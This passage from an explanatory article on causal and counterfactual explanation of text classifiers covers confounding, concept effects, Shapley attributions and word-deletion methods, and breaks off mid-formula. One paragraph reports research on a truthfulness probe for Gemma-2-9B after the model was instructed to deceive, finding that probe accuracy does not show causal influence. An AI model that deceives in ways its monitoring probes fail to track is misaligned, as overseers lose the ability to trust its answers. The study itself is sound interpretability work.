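# Causal and counterfactual explanation of neural text classifiers

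## What it means to ask which words caused a prediction

A neural text classifier is a computer program that reads a text and returns a label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or qualified or unqualified for a CV. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell by looking at them why a particular text received a particular label. In causal explanation, an investigator tries to find out by experiment, changing a word, a property that the text expresses or a number inside the network, and measuring how much the output changes. A counterfactual explanation does this for a single text and describes what the classifier would have returned if that text had differed in one respect.

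Such explanations are wanted partly because classifiers can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) mentions classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some do decently when given only the second sentence, which means that accidental cues in the dataset reveal the answer.

### From text to probability

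Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the standard design in *Speech and Language Processing*. The usual example is BERT, a model from 2018. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries in the original English BERT). Each token has an embedding, which is a list of numbers (768 in BERT). The embeddings pass through a stack of layers (twelve in BERT), and each layer recomputes every token's list by mixing in information from the other tokens. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations, or its internal representation of the text.

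BERT also places a special marker in front of the text, and the marker's final activations represent the whole text. A small final layer turns these activations into a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, a single logit *z* is enough. The probability of "positive" is then 1/(1 + e^−z), so a logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5.

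Each layer mixes information between tokens through attention. An attention weight is the share that one token contributes to another token's new activations. To compute the weights for a token, the network scores it against every token in the text, exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. BERT does this twelve times in each of its twelve layers, producing 144 sets of weights for every text.

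A gradient gives the rate at which the logit would rise or fall if one number in a token's embedding changed by a tiny amount and all the other numbers in the input stayed the same.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

The running example is a toy classifier with one layer and one set of attention weights. Its input is the review "Dull but superb.", which has four tokens. Each token has a fixed strength, which corresponds to the exponentiated score in a real network. A token's attention weight is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. Each token also has a value, which is the information it contributes.

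| Token | Strength | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 2 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| but | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 2 | 0.2 | +3 | +0.6 |
| full stop | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 10 | 1.0 | | 0.4 |

The logit is five times the attention-weighted sum of the values, or 5 × 0.4 = 2.0, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.88. Each token's strength and value are fixed, but its weight depends on the other tokens present, because its strength is divided by the total strength of all the tokens.

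### Fine-tuned models and prompted ones

The two main kinds of text classifier today are fine-tuned models and prompted large language models. To fine-tune a model, engineers take a network already trained on a large body of general text, add a classification layer and train the whole network on labelled examples. To prompt a large language model, they give it an instruction that lists the labels, and it answers without further training. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared BERT-family models with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks. The fine-tuned models were competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay.

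Prompted models now do some of this work. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested "typed decision models", a new kind of service that takes a text and a question and returns a probability for each permitted answer. With a prompt alone, such a model equalled or beat the original predictor on 12 of 46 published test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original predictor was trained on labels from its own paper. Fine-tuning remained the most accurate option overall.

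The experiments that can be used to explain a prediction depend on the kind of classifier. Researchers can inspect the logits, activations and gradients of a fine-tuned model running on their own machine. Valdes Gonzalez points out that interfaces to large language models typically return only a label, or a proxy probability that is hard to compare across versions. Even Jev, the main typed decision model that Šuppa and Kopčan tested, rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so an intervention that moved the output from 0.881 to 0.884 would appear to have no effect.

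### Cause and effect over a cup of coffee

The vocabulary of causal inference is older than neural networks and easier to learn away from them. Suppose someone sometimes drinks coffee in the evening and wants to know what it does to the night's sleep. Let C be 1 on evenings with coffee and 0 otherwise, let D be 1 when a deadline falls on the next day, and let the hours of sleep be

S = 8 − 0.5C − D + U,

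where U is noise and stands for everything the equation leaves out, such as a barking dog or a waking baby. A set of equations of this kind, one for each variable, that give its value in terms of its direct causes and a noise term, is a structural causal model. Drawn as arrows from causes to effects, it becomes a causal graph.

If the person drinks coffee only before deadlines, nights with coffee average 6.5 hours of sleep and nights without it average 8. Coffee accounts for half an hour of that gap. The deadline accounts for the other hour, because it both prompts the coffee and shortens sleep. A common cause like this is called a **confounder**. An **intervention** removes the confounding because somebody hides the coffee or pours a cup regardless of the deadline. This is written do(C = 0) or do(C = 1), which replaces the equation for C with the chosen value and leaves the other equations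 unchanged. The difference in average sleep between the two interventions is half an hour.

A **counterfactual** concerns one particular night. On Tuesday the person had a deadline, drank coffee and slept for 6 hours. The equation predicts 6.5 hours, so the noise that night was −0.5. If we keep that noise and set C to 0, we find that the person would have slept for 6.5 hours without coffee.

If coffee shortens sleep and short sleep makes the person tired the next day, sleep is a **mediator** between coffee and tiredness. Comparing only nights of equal sleep would hide the part of coffee's effect that runs through sleep. A **collider** is a common effect of two variables, such as a kitchen light that goes on late in the evening either for coffee or to warm the baby's bottle. Among nights when the light was on, all those without coffee are nights with a wakeful baby, so a comparison limited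 to these nights will make coffee seem better for sleep than it is.

Texts also have confounders. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) consider a classifier that judges the sentiment of news articles. A commentator who dislikes a politician will pick harsh adjectives to describe them. Articles with harsh adjectives therefore also differ from those with kind ones in whom they discuss, so the difference in the classifier's average output between the two groups does not equal the effect of the adjectives.

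*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a research centre that trains a classifier to detect a diagnosis from doctors' notes at several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, so formatting correlates with the diagnosis and the classifier learns to rely on it. An explanation of the classifier that left out formatting would be wrong, because formatting is a cause of the prediction even though it does not cause the disease.

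### What a network holds and what it uses

To look for the cause of a prediction inside a network, researchers commonly use a probe, a small second classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the network's activations alone. A successful probe shows that the network encodes the property, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Lyu and colleagues therefore separate research on what information a model encodes from research on why it makes a given prediction, which is the causal question.

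In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that pre-transformer networks can encode information that doesn't help with their task. They trained classifiers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from the resulting sentence representations about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did hardly better on classifiers trained on all tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. With randomly initialized embeddings, the probe's accuracy mostly fell to between 60 and 63%.

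Erasing a property from a model's activations tests more directly whether the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this to BERT while it predicted words. A probe could detect the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing that information left BERT's word accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.2% compared with 94.0% before. Removing fine-grained parts of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Part of that fall came from general damage to the activations, because removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy to 56.5%.

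The same gap appears in a larger and more recent model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model that had been instructed to deceive when answering "true" or "false". They split the model's activations into 16,384 features and removed small groups of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used to choose the features, the first two figures were closer, at about 12% and 8.5%. The features a probe uses may well have some influence on the model's answer, but the probe's accuracy does not measure how much.

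### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating two properties of explanations that much earlier work had conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what the model relied on. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

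Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a hypothetical system to show that a useful explanation need not be faithful. The system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with its help, because sensible-looking highlights would tell them when to trust the label, but the highlights would have no connection with how the classifier arrived at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye either, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Since any explanation simplifies, they conclude that faithfulness has to be a matter of degree.

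Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, looked for a link between plausibility and faithfulness in three language models. They scored plausibility by how much the words an explanation highlighted overlapped with the words human annotators had marked. They scored faithfulness by how often the highlighted words alone preserved the prediction better than the same number of random words. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With about 400 texts per model, they could easily have missed a correlation smaller than 0.14, but they would have detected a strong one.

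The confusion is more likely when language models write their own explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, cites evidence that people often find these explanations persuasive even when the prediction is wrong.

### The missing half of the comparison

In medicine, a patient either takes a drug or does not, so no one can observe the outcome the same patient would have had otherwise. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and randomised trials work around it by comparing groups.

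A classifier poses no such problem, because it can be run again on an altered text with everything inside the network unchanged. Unless the model picks its answers partly at random, as language models can, any difference between the two outputs is due to the alteration. In the hospital example, let X(z) be the note that a doctor would have written about the same diagnosis at hospital z, and f(X(z)) the classifier's output on that note. Computing f(X(z)) from X(z) takes a fraction of a second, but X(z) is missing because no doctor ever wrote it.

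How hard it is to construct an alternative text depends on what one wants to change. Removing "dull" from the four-token review "Dull but superb." is easy, although one still has to choose between "But superb.", "Superb." and "Lively but superb.", and the choice slightly changes the question being asked. Changing the politician in a news article is much harder. Feder and colleagues note in *CausaLM* that a classifier could probably still identify the politician after the name was removed, because the choice of politician also affects the topics and the other people in the story. In 2021 they considered realistic texts of this kind too hard to generate in most cases, and altered the network's representation instead.

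Language models can now write counterfactual texts. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) specify a structural causal model for documents such as CVs, change one concept, apply the model's equations to work out what else changes, and have a language model write the result. They keep the noise terms, which include a template and an invented author, fixed. This yields exact counterfactuals for synthetic documents. For a real person's review, the equations and noise are unknown, so the counterfactual text has to rest on assumptions about what that person would have written.

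## Deciding which effect to measure, and what must be assumed

The assumptions an investigator must make depend on the effect they want to measure. They can replace "superb" with "dull" in a restaurant review without a theory of how diners write reviews, but they need one to work out what the same diner would have written about a worse meal.

### The choices that fix the question

The question "Did the food determine the rating?" is too vague to test until an investigator chooses whether to change a word, a concept or an activation inside the network. Changing each one measures a different effect. For example, deleting every adjective from a review measures the effect of the adjectives, but Feder and colleagues point out in *CausaLM* that it does not measure the effect of the more abstract property that adjectives only partly express.

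The measured effect of a concept depends on what the concept is changed to. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a four-star review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". If the lobster becomes terrible, the rating falls to two stars, an effect of −2. If the review no longer mentions the lobster, the rating falls to three, an effect of −1. Some concepts are hard to remove. An English text about a person usually reveals their gender through "he" or "she", so the realistic alternative is the other gender. *CausaLM* nevertheless compares a representation that contains the concept with one that lacks it, which Feder and colleagues list as a limitation.

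An investigator also has to decide whether to measure the effect on one text or the average effect over many. Abraham and colleagues distinguish the effect on one actual review, the average effect across reviews, and the size of that average regardless of its direction, and they regard the first as the most practical. Averages can also mislead. If a change raises the probability of "positive" by 0.3 for half the texts and lowers it by 0.3 for the rest, the average effect is zero, although every predicted probability changed. Ignoring the sign of the average does not help, because the effects have already cancelled.

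The last choice is whether to measure the effect on the label, the probability or the logit. If the logit starts at −0.5, raising it by 1 takes the probability from 0.38 to 0.62 and flips the label. If it starts at 4, the same rise takes the probability from 0.982 to 0.993 and doesn't change the label. Measuring only labels will therefore miss most effects, and measuring probabilities will give small effects wherever the classifier is already confident. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that score each input's contribution to the output, takes the logit as the quantity to explain.

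### Average and individual effects

The standard measure of an average effect is the **causal concept effect** (CaCE), which Goyal, Feder and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019). For a concept C that changes from c to c′, it is

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where f(X) is the classifier's output on text X and E stands for the average over all the texts that the writing process could produce under the intervention.

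The **individual causal concept effect** (ICaCE) concerns one text x that somebody actually wrote:

ICaCE = E[f(X′) | x, do(C = c′)] − f(x).

Here X′ is the text that the same circumstances would have produced with C set to c′. The formula still contains an average because the same diner could have worded a complaint in several ways. An investigator usually has only one rewritten text x′ and computes f(x′) − f(x).

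With three or more classes, f returns a list of probabilities, and the effect is a list of changes. Suppose f returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the original text and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for the counterfactual one. The changes are −0.2, −0.1 and +0.3. Such changes always add up to zero, so Feder and colleagues add their absolute values in *CausaLM*, which here gives 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. Half of this total, 0.3, is the probability that moved from one class to another. A single number is convenient for ranking concepts, but it does not show which class gained.

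The result also depends on whether averaging comes before or after taking absolute values. *CausaLM* defines the effect by averaging over texts first. If 0.3 of probability shifts from the first class to the third for one text and shifts back for another, that order gives an effect of 0, while taking absolute values for each text before averaging gives 0.6. Anyone who reports such a figure should state which order they used.

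### The network's computation and the writing of the text

Explanations of text classifiers involve two causal graphs that people often confuse. One describes the network's computation, from tokens through activations to the output. The other describes how the text is written, including the writer's circumstances, the concepts they express and the words they choose. Goyal and colleagues show this difference for images in a diagram with thin arrows from the concepts to the image and a thick arrow from the image to the classifier's output. The thick arrow represents a mechanism that investigators have direct access to, while the thin arrows represent a natural process that they can only approximate.

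An investigator can establish some claims just by running the model, without any theory of why people write as they do. Examples are "changing this token to that one raises the logit by 0.4", "the classifier gives these two CVs different scores", and "copying this activation from one run into another flips the label".

The claim that a classifier would have scored an applicant higher if she had been a man depends on what her CV would then have contained. It might have listed other hobbies, a different employment history or no career break. Given a set of paired CVs, we can measure the average difference in the network's output within the pairs, but whether this is the effect of gender depends on whether the pairs correctly represent how the CVs would have differed. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*,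 therefore treat a causal graph of the concepts as the first requirement for estimating such an effect.

### Food, service and three different stories

A small example shows how much the writing process matters even when the classifier holds no secrets. Suppose a model scores restaurant reviews as

score = 1 + 2 × food + 1 × service,

where each concept is 1 if the review reports it as good and 0 if bad. Half the reviews report good food. Good service appears in 80% of the good-food reviews and 20% of the bad-food ones.

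The good-food reviews then average 1 + 2 + 0.8 = 3.8 and the bad-food ones 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The plain difference is 2.6. Whether 2.6 is the effect of food depends on why good food and good service occur together.

Food and service may have a common cause, such as competent managers who hire both good cooks and good waiters. Intervening to make the food good then leaves the service as it was, good in half the reviews, and the effect of food is 2.0. Alternatively, good food may lead to good service, perhaps because waiters who get fewer complaints are friendlier. Intervening to make the food good then improves the service as well, and the total effect is 2.6, the sum of a direct effect of 2.0 and an indirect effect of 0.6 through service.

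| Comparison | Good food | Bad food | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews as they come | 3.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Intervention on food, common cause | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Intervention on food, food improves service | 3.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| The same, with service held fixed | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The arrow could also run from service to food, if careful waiters pass on orders correctly and the kitchen cooks better as a result. The effect of food is then 2.0 again, but the total effect of service rises from 1.0 to 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. All three stories produce the same reviews, so no amount of review data can show which one is true. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with four causal models in which two features have the same distribution and correlation but different causal relationships.

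When food does affect service, the choice between 2.6 and 2.0 depends on the purpose. Gat and colleagues describe a classifier that suggests diagnoses from patients' messages. A bad cough can cause a sore throat, so a patient with a milder cough might also report less throat pain. To estimate the direct effect of the cough, they told GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep the sore throat fixed. To estimate the total effect, they told it that the cough could affect the throat. Of the two rewritten texts they show for the total effect, one barely changed the throat symptoms and the other made them clearly milder. A single rewritten text therefore can't give a reliable estimate of a total effect, and even an estimate from many texts will be wrong if the language model is wrong about how often a cough causes a sore throat.

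Research on how texts affect human readers makes a related distinction between isolated and natural effects. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, define the isolated effect of an attribute as its effect when the rest of the language has the same distribution with and without it. The natural effect also includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies the attribute. In the restaurant example, the isolated effect of food is 2.0 and the natural effect is 2.6, whatever the reason for the correlation. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives a reason to measure the natural effect. Optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, so its effect without that emotion is hard to interpret. The natural effect is seriously limited as an explanation of a classifier, however, because it can be large for a concept that the classifier ignores.

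### What has to hold

An investigator can estimate a concept's effect by editing texts or by comparing existing ones. Editing resembles a randomised trial because the investigator decides which version gets the concept, whereas in existing texts this depends on the writer's circumstances. Feder and colleagues note in their survey of causal inference for language that randomisation deals with confounding and ensures overlap between the groups, but does not guarantee that the treatment is well defined. Editing also deals with confounding and overlap without guaranteeing a well-defined treatment.

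The intervention must be well defined. Every way of carrying out do(C = c′) should have the same effect, or the investigator should say which ways count. "Make the food bad" covers both a bland lobster and a case of food poisoning, and a classifier may react very differently to the two. Feder and colleagues give the example of turning American English into British English. "Colors" clearly becomes "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the writer's country affects the content or only the spelling. If several competent editors follow the same instruction and the classifier's outputs differ across their versions, the intervention is not well defined. Making the instruction more specific helps, as does reporting the spread of outputs.

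**Changing one concept alone.** The definition of CaCE assumes that one can change a concept without changing anything that does not depend on it. Goyal and colleagues observe that this can fail if concepts exclude one another. In *CausaLM*, Feder and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a doctor's recommendation depends only on the patient's depression, and the clinical note depends only on the recommendation. It is then impossible to imagine a note in which the depression changes but the recommendation does not, and a note without any recommendation would be blank. In milder cases, the failure can be detected when annotators label the concepts that were meant to stay fixed differently before and after the edit. Restaurant reviews suit this assumption well, since a writer can criticise the lobster and still praise the decor.

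**No unmeasured confounding.** Investigators who compare existing texts must measure enough of the common causes, or of the variables through which they act, to remove their influence. The standard technique is back-door adjustment, which blocks back-door paths. These are routes from the concept to the output that begin with an arrow pointing into the concept. In the common-cause story, one such path runs from food back to the manager, then to service, then to the score. Investigators can block it by comparing only reviews with the same quality of service. When service is good, the average score is 4 for good food and 2 for bad food. When service is bad, the averages are 3 and 1. The difference is 2.0 in both groups, so the average weighted by each group's share of all reviews is also 2.0. In some graphs, the measured variables cannot isolate the effect, even with more data of the same kind.

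If service goes unmeasured, the investigator gets 2.6 and nothing in the result looks wrong. Goyal and colleagues used images of red and green bars to show how badly this can mislead. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and made 90% of the horizontal bars but only 10% of the vertical ones red. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the CaCE of colour was zero. But TCAV, an explanation method based on correlations, gave colour an importance of 1.0, up from zero when the colours were balanced.

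An estimate that shifts as the investigator controls for more concepts may be confounded. In *CausaLM*, Feder and colleagues estimated the effect of the topic "movies" on a sentiment classifier in three versions of a dataset. Adding a second control concept moved the estimates by at most 0.017, from starting values between 0.207 and 0.605. This suggests that the added concept was not a major source of confounding, though concepts they left out could still be.

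Lin and colleagues put a limit on the damage from omitted variables:

bias ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D.

In this formula, σ is the typical error in predicting the outcome from the measured variables, and ν grows as the groups with and without the concept become harder to compare. The investigator has to guess C_Y and C_D, which express how much the omitted variables would add to predictions of the outcome and to the weights in the comparison. The investigator can use the formula to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to reverse the sign of an estimate, but not to find out whether one exists.

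**Overlap** requires that texts with and without the concept both occur for every combination of the control variables. If all good-food reviews reported good service and no bad-food review did, the difference would be 3.0, and an investigator who did not know the scoring formula could not divide it between food and service. An effect of 3 for food and 0 for service would fit the data as well as the true effects.

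Near-failures are more common than complete ones. A standard correction weights each review by one over the probability of its food rating given its service. With the 80/20 split, reviews with the rarer combinations count five times and ν is 2.5. With a 99/1 split they count a hundred times, ν is about 10, and a few odd reviews can determine the result. Lin and colleagues describe a trade-off for text, in which a rich numerical representation captures more of the confounders but also tends to reveal whether the concept is present, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Extreme probabilities and very large weights are signs of a near-failure.

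Editing only partly avoids this difficulty. An investigator can always write the missing review, one that praises the food and criticizes the service, and run the classifier on it. But if the training data contained no such reviews, the output shows how the classifier handles unfamiliar text, which may differ from how it handles ordinary reviews.

**Leaving mediators and colliders alone.** Adjustment can also do harm. If good food improves service, comparing reviews with the same service hides the part of food's effect that works through service, just as comparing nights of equal sleep hid part of coffee's effect. The arithmetic is the same as for the correct adjustment in the common-cause story, so the investigator can tell only from the graph whether the adjustment removed a bias or part of the effect.

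Colliders can bias an estimate even when the concepts are unrelated. Suppose food and service are independent and each is good half the time, but a website features only reviews in which at least one of them was good. Every featured review with bad food then reports good service and scores 2.0, while those with good food average 3.5. The difference is 1.5, although the effect of food is still 2.0. Investigators can introduce this error without adjusting for anything if their dataset was selected in this way. Gat and colleagues therefore use the graph to determine which concepts to hold fixed and which to leave free, and include the list in the instructions for the language model that rewrites the text.

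### What to put in place of a missing feature

The two causal graphs also underlie a long dispute about attribution scores. Many of these scores are Shapley values, which come from a game theory formula for dividing a payoff among players. To compute them, an investigator reveals an input's features to the model one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. The model still needs a value for each feature not yet revealed.

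The conditional approach draws the missing values from cases that share the features already revealed. The interventional approach draws them from all cases, whatever the revealed features are. If x_S stands for the revealed features and X_R for the rest, the expected outputs are

conditional: E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: E[f(x_S, X_R)].

Suppose a review with good food and good service scores 4.0 against an average of 2.5, which leaves 1.5 to divide between food and service. Under the interventional approach, revealing the food first raises the expected score from 2.5 to 3.5, and revealing it second raises it from 3.0 to 4.0, so food gets 1.0. Under the conditional approach, good food is also evidence of good service, so revealing it first raises the expected score by 1.3, to 3.8. Revealing it second adds only 0.4, because the good service was already evidence of good food.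 Food gets the average of 1.3 and 0.4, which is 0.85.

| Approach | Food | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Conditional | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Causal, if food improves service | 1.15 | 0.35 |

The theory behind SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, used conditional expectations, which the software approximated with interventional ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the interventional expectations were right and the conditional ones wrong. In their example, two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The conditional approach attributes 0.25 of this to each feature, even though the model never uses the second, while the interventional approach attributes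 all 0.5 to the first.

Their argument depends on distinguishing a real object's features from the program's numerical inputs. An investigator can change the inputs without changing the object. The only causal knowledge this requires is that a program's inputs cause its output, so the relations among the real features do not matter.

The main objection to the interventional approach is that it combines feature values that never occur together. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, report the complaint that it tests models on "impossible data points". For example, replacing "superb" in "Dull but superb." without considering the other words could easily produce "Dull but Tuesday." *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds that the conditional approach requires a further model of how the features relate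 to one another, while the interventional approach tests the classifier on inputs outside the distribution of its training data.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of score, and set the top-ranked features to their average values one after another. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This result was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score equals the change in the model's raw score when that feature is set to its average. In a more informative test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes and checked which ranking better recovered those 40. The conditional ranking did better, because the model used only a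 few genes from each correlated group and the conditional scores spread credit to the others. That helps researchers find relevant genes, but someone explaining a classifier wants to know which features the classifier used.

Heskes and colleagues objected that the interventional approach captures only direct effects, so a feature that acts entirely through others gets no credit. They proposed causal Shapley values, in which the missing features respond to an intervention on the revealed ones according to a causal graph of the real world. In the example, food's share rises to 1.15 if food improves service. If food and service are instead correlated through a common cause, the scores are the same as under the interventional approach. The conditional scores are 0.85 and 0.65 in both cases because they depend on the correlation, not on its cause.

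Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when the claim is about which inputs a classifier used, provided that the substituted values make reasonable text. A claim about the total effect of a concept requires a causal graph of the writing process, as Heskes and colleagues argue. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still treat the choice between conditional and interventional values as a modelling decision that authors should report. They note that the two agree only when the features are independent, which is rarely true of words in a sentence.

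### When the classifier's answer is partly random

The discussion so far assumes that the classifier always returns the same output for the same text. A prompted language model may instead draw its output at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how much the outputs vary. If such a model labelled a review "positive", what label would it have produced on that occasion had the food been bad?

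Beckers (2025) discusses two answers in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*. One is to run the model on the altered text and take its output. Earlier researchers developed the other, which is to keep Monday's random draw and change only the text, much as the coffee example kept the noise of one particular night. The two answers agree at temperature zero, where the model behaves at least approximately as an ordinary function.

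The result of keeping the random draw depends on how the program turns random numbers into answers, although keeping it sounds more faithful to the idea of a counterfactual. In a numerical version of an example from Beckers, a model labels the original review "positive" 40% of the time and the altered one 50% of the time. Suppose it decides by rolling a ten-sided die and labels the original "positive" on a roll of 1 to 4. For the altered review, one program might output "positive" on 1 to 5 and another on 5 to 9, which both give 50%. If the original came out "positive", the roll was between 1 and 4, so with the same roll the altered review would always be "positive" under the first program and "negative" under the second.

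Beckers prefers to treat the draw as truly random, so that Monday's answer gives no information about what the model would have output for a different prompt. This approach has the practical advantage of working with any model one can query. The alternative in the literature uses a sampling scheme that favours counterfactual answers close to the original. Beckers considers that useful for some purposes but unhelpful for explanation, where the aim is to find small changes to the text that change the answer.

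If f is the probability of a label, the disagreement does not change the effect being measured. CaCE and ICaCE then depend only on such probabilities, and both programs in the example raise the probability of "positive" by 0.1. An investigator who can read the probabilities directly needs one run per text, while one who sees only labels has to estimate them from repeated runs. With 100 runs of each review, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, which is too large to establish an effect of 0.1. With 1,000 runs of each, it falls to about 0.02.

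## Removing and replacing words

The simplest experiment on a classifier is to remove a word from a text and run the classifier again. The investigator has to decide what to put in the word's place and whether to change other words at the same time. These decisions also determine how many runs the experiment takes, from one extra run per word to thousands for a single text.

### Deleting one word at a time

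In **leave-one-out deletion**, the investigator removes the token at position i from a text x and computes its attribution score,

a_i = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ),

where x₋ᵢ is the shortened text. A positive score means that the token supported the prediction. A text of 20 tokens takes 21 runs.

In the toy classifier's review, "Dull but superb.", deleting "superb" reduces the total strength of the tokens from 10 to 8. "Dull" is the only remaining token with a nonzero value, and its weight rises to 2/8, so the logit is 5 × 2/8 × (−1) = −1.25, which is 3.25 below the original 2.0. If the investigator instead replaces "superb" with a neutral token that has the same strength and a value of zero, the total strength stays at 10 and the logit falls to 5 × 0.2 × (−1) = −1.0.

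| Token | Logit after deletion | Change | Logit after neutral replacement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | −1.25 | −3.25 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| dull | 3.75 | +1.75 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| but | 2.22 | +0.22 | 2.0 | 0 |
| full stop | 4.0 | +2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Deleting the full stop changes the logit more than deleting "dull" does, even though the full stop's value is zero. The full stop takes up half the attention, so deleting it doubles the weight of every other token and therefore the logit. Replacing it with a neutral token of equal strength changes nothing, because the new token takes up the same half. Both results are correct. The full stop does hold the logit down, which is useful to know when studying the computation, but the replacement figures are more useful for finding which words express the sentiment. In a real network, however, no ready-made token has exactly the same strength and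 no content.

Deleting a single token usually has little effect on real classifiers. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted one token at a time from the texts of three datasets and found that the accuracy of BERT classifiers fell by only 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points.

### Putting something in the word's place

BERT learned general knowledge of language by predicting words hidden behind a special mask token, so this token is a natural substitute for a missing word. Using it takes no more computation than deletion and keeps the other words in their positions. Researchers also replace the word with a token for unknown words, replace its embedding with zeros, or prevent the network from attending to it. In the toy classifier, ignoring a token is the same as deleting it.

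Mask tokens are a problem because ordinary fine-tuning never teaches the classifier how they should affect the label. Suppose the toy classifier had a mask token with strength 1 and an arbitrary value of −2. Replacing "but" with it would lower the logit from 2.0 to 1.0, so "but" would seem to have supported the positive label.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give a real example. A classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a probability of 0.979 for "positive". Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which normally only fills unused space, lowered this to 0.890. Kim and colleagues therefore proposed **infilling**, in which a language model suggests words for the gap. They average the classifier's output over the suggestions, weighted by how likely each one is:

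p(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ p(y | w, x₋ᵢ) × p(w | x₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary would require more than 30,000 runs per position, so they dropped words with a likelihood below 0.00001. The score is the difference in log-odds between the original probability and this average. Over 500 explanations, words that annotators had tagged as neutral received an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when zeros replaced the word.

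Infilling fails when the language model can predict the missing word. In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The classifier's average output is then almost the same as its original output, and "hot" gets a score near zero however heavily the classifier relies on it. Pham and colleagues found that BERT's top prediction was the original word in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the dataset.

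This kind of infilling takes the conditional approach to missing features, because the replacement depends on the remaining words. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that infilling single words identified important words better than deletion did. The original evidence for infilling came from a test that also replaced words with BERT's suggestions, which biased the comparison in its favour.

### Averaging over many subsets

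Changing one word at a time also misses redundancy. Suppose a classifier flags a comment if it contains either of two insults:

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the insult is present and 0 if not. When both are present, deleting either one leaves the output at 1, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero. Deleting both takes the output from 1 to 0. The scores suggest that neither insult mattered, although together they account for the whole prediction.

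The remedy is to remove words in many combinations. LIME, a popular method from 2016, generates random versions of the text with words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear formula to the results. If z is a list of ones and zeros that records which words remain, LIME chooses the word scores w that minimize

Σ π(z) × (f(text with words z) − w·z)²,

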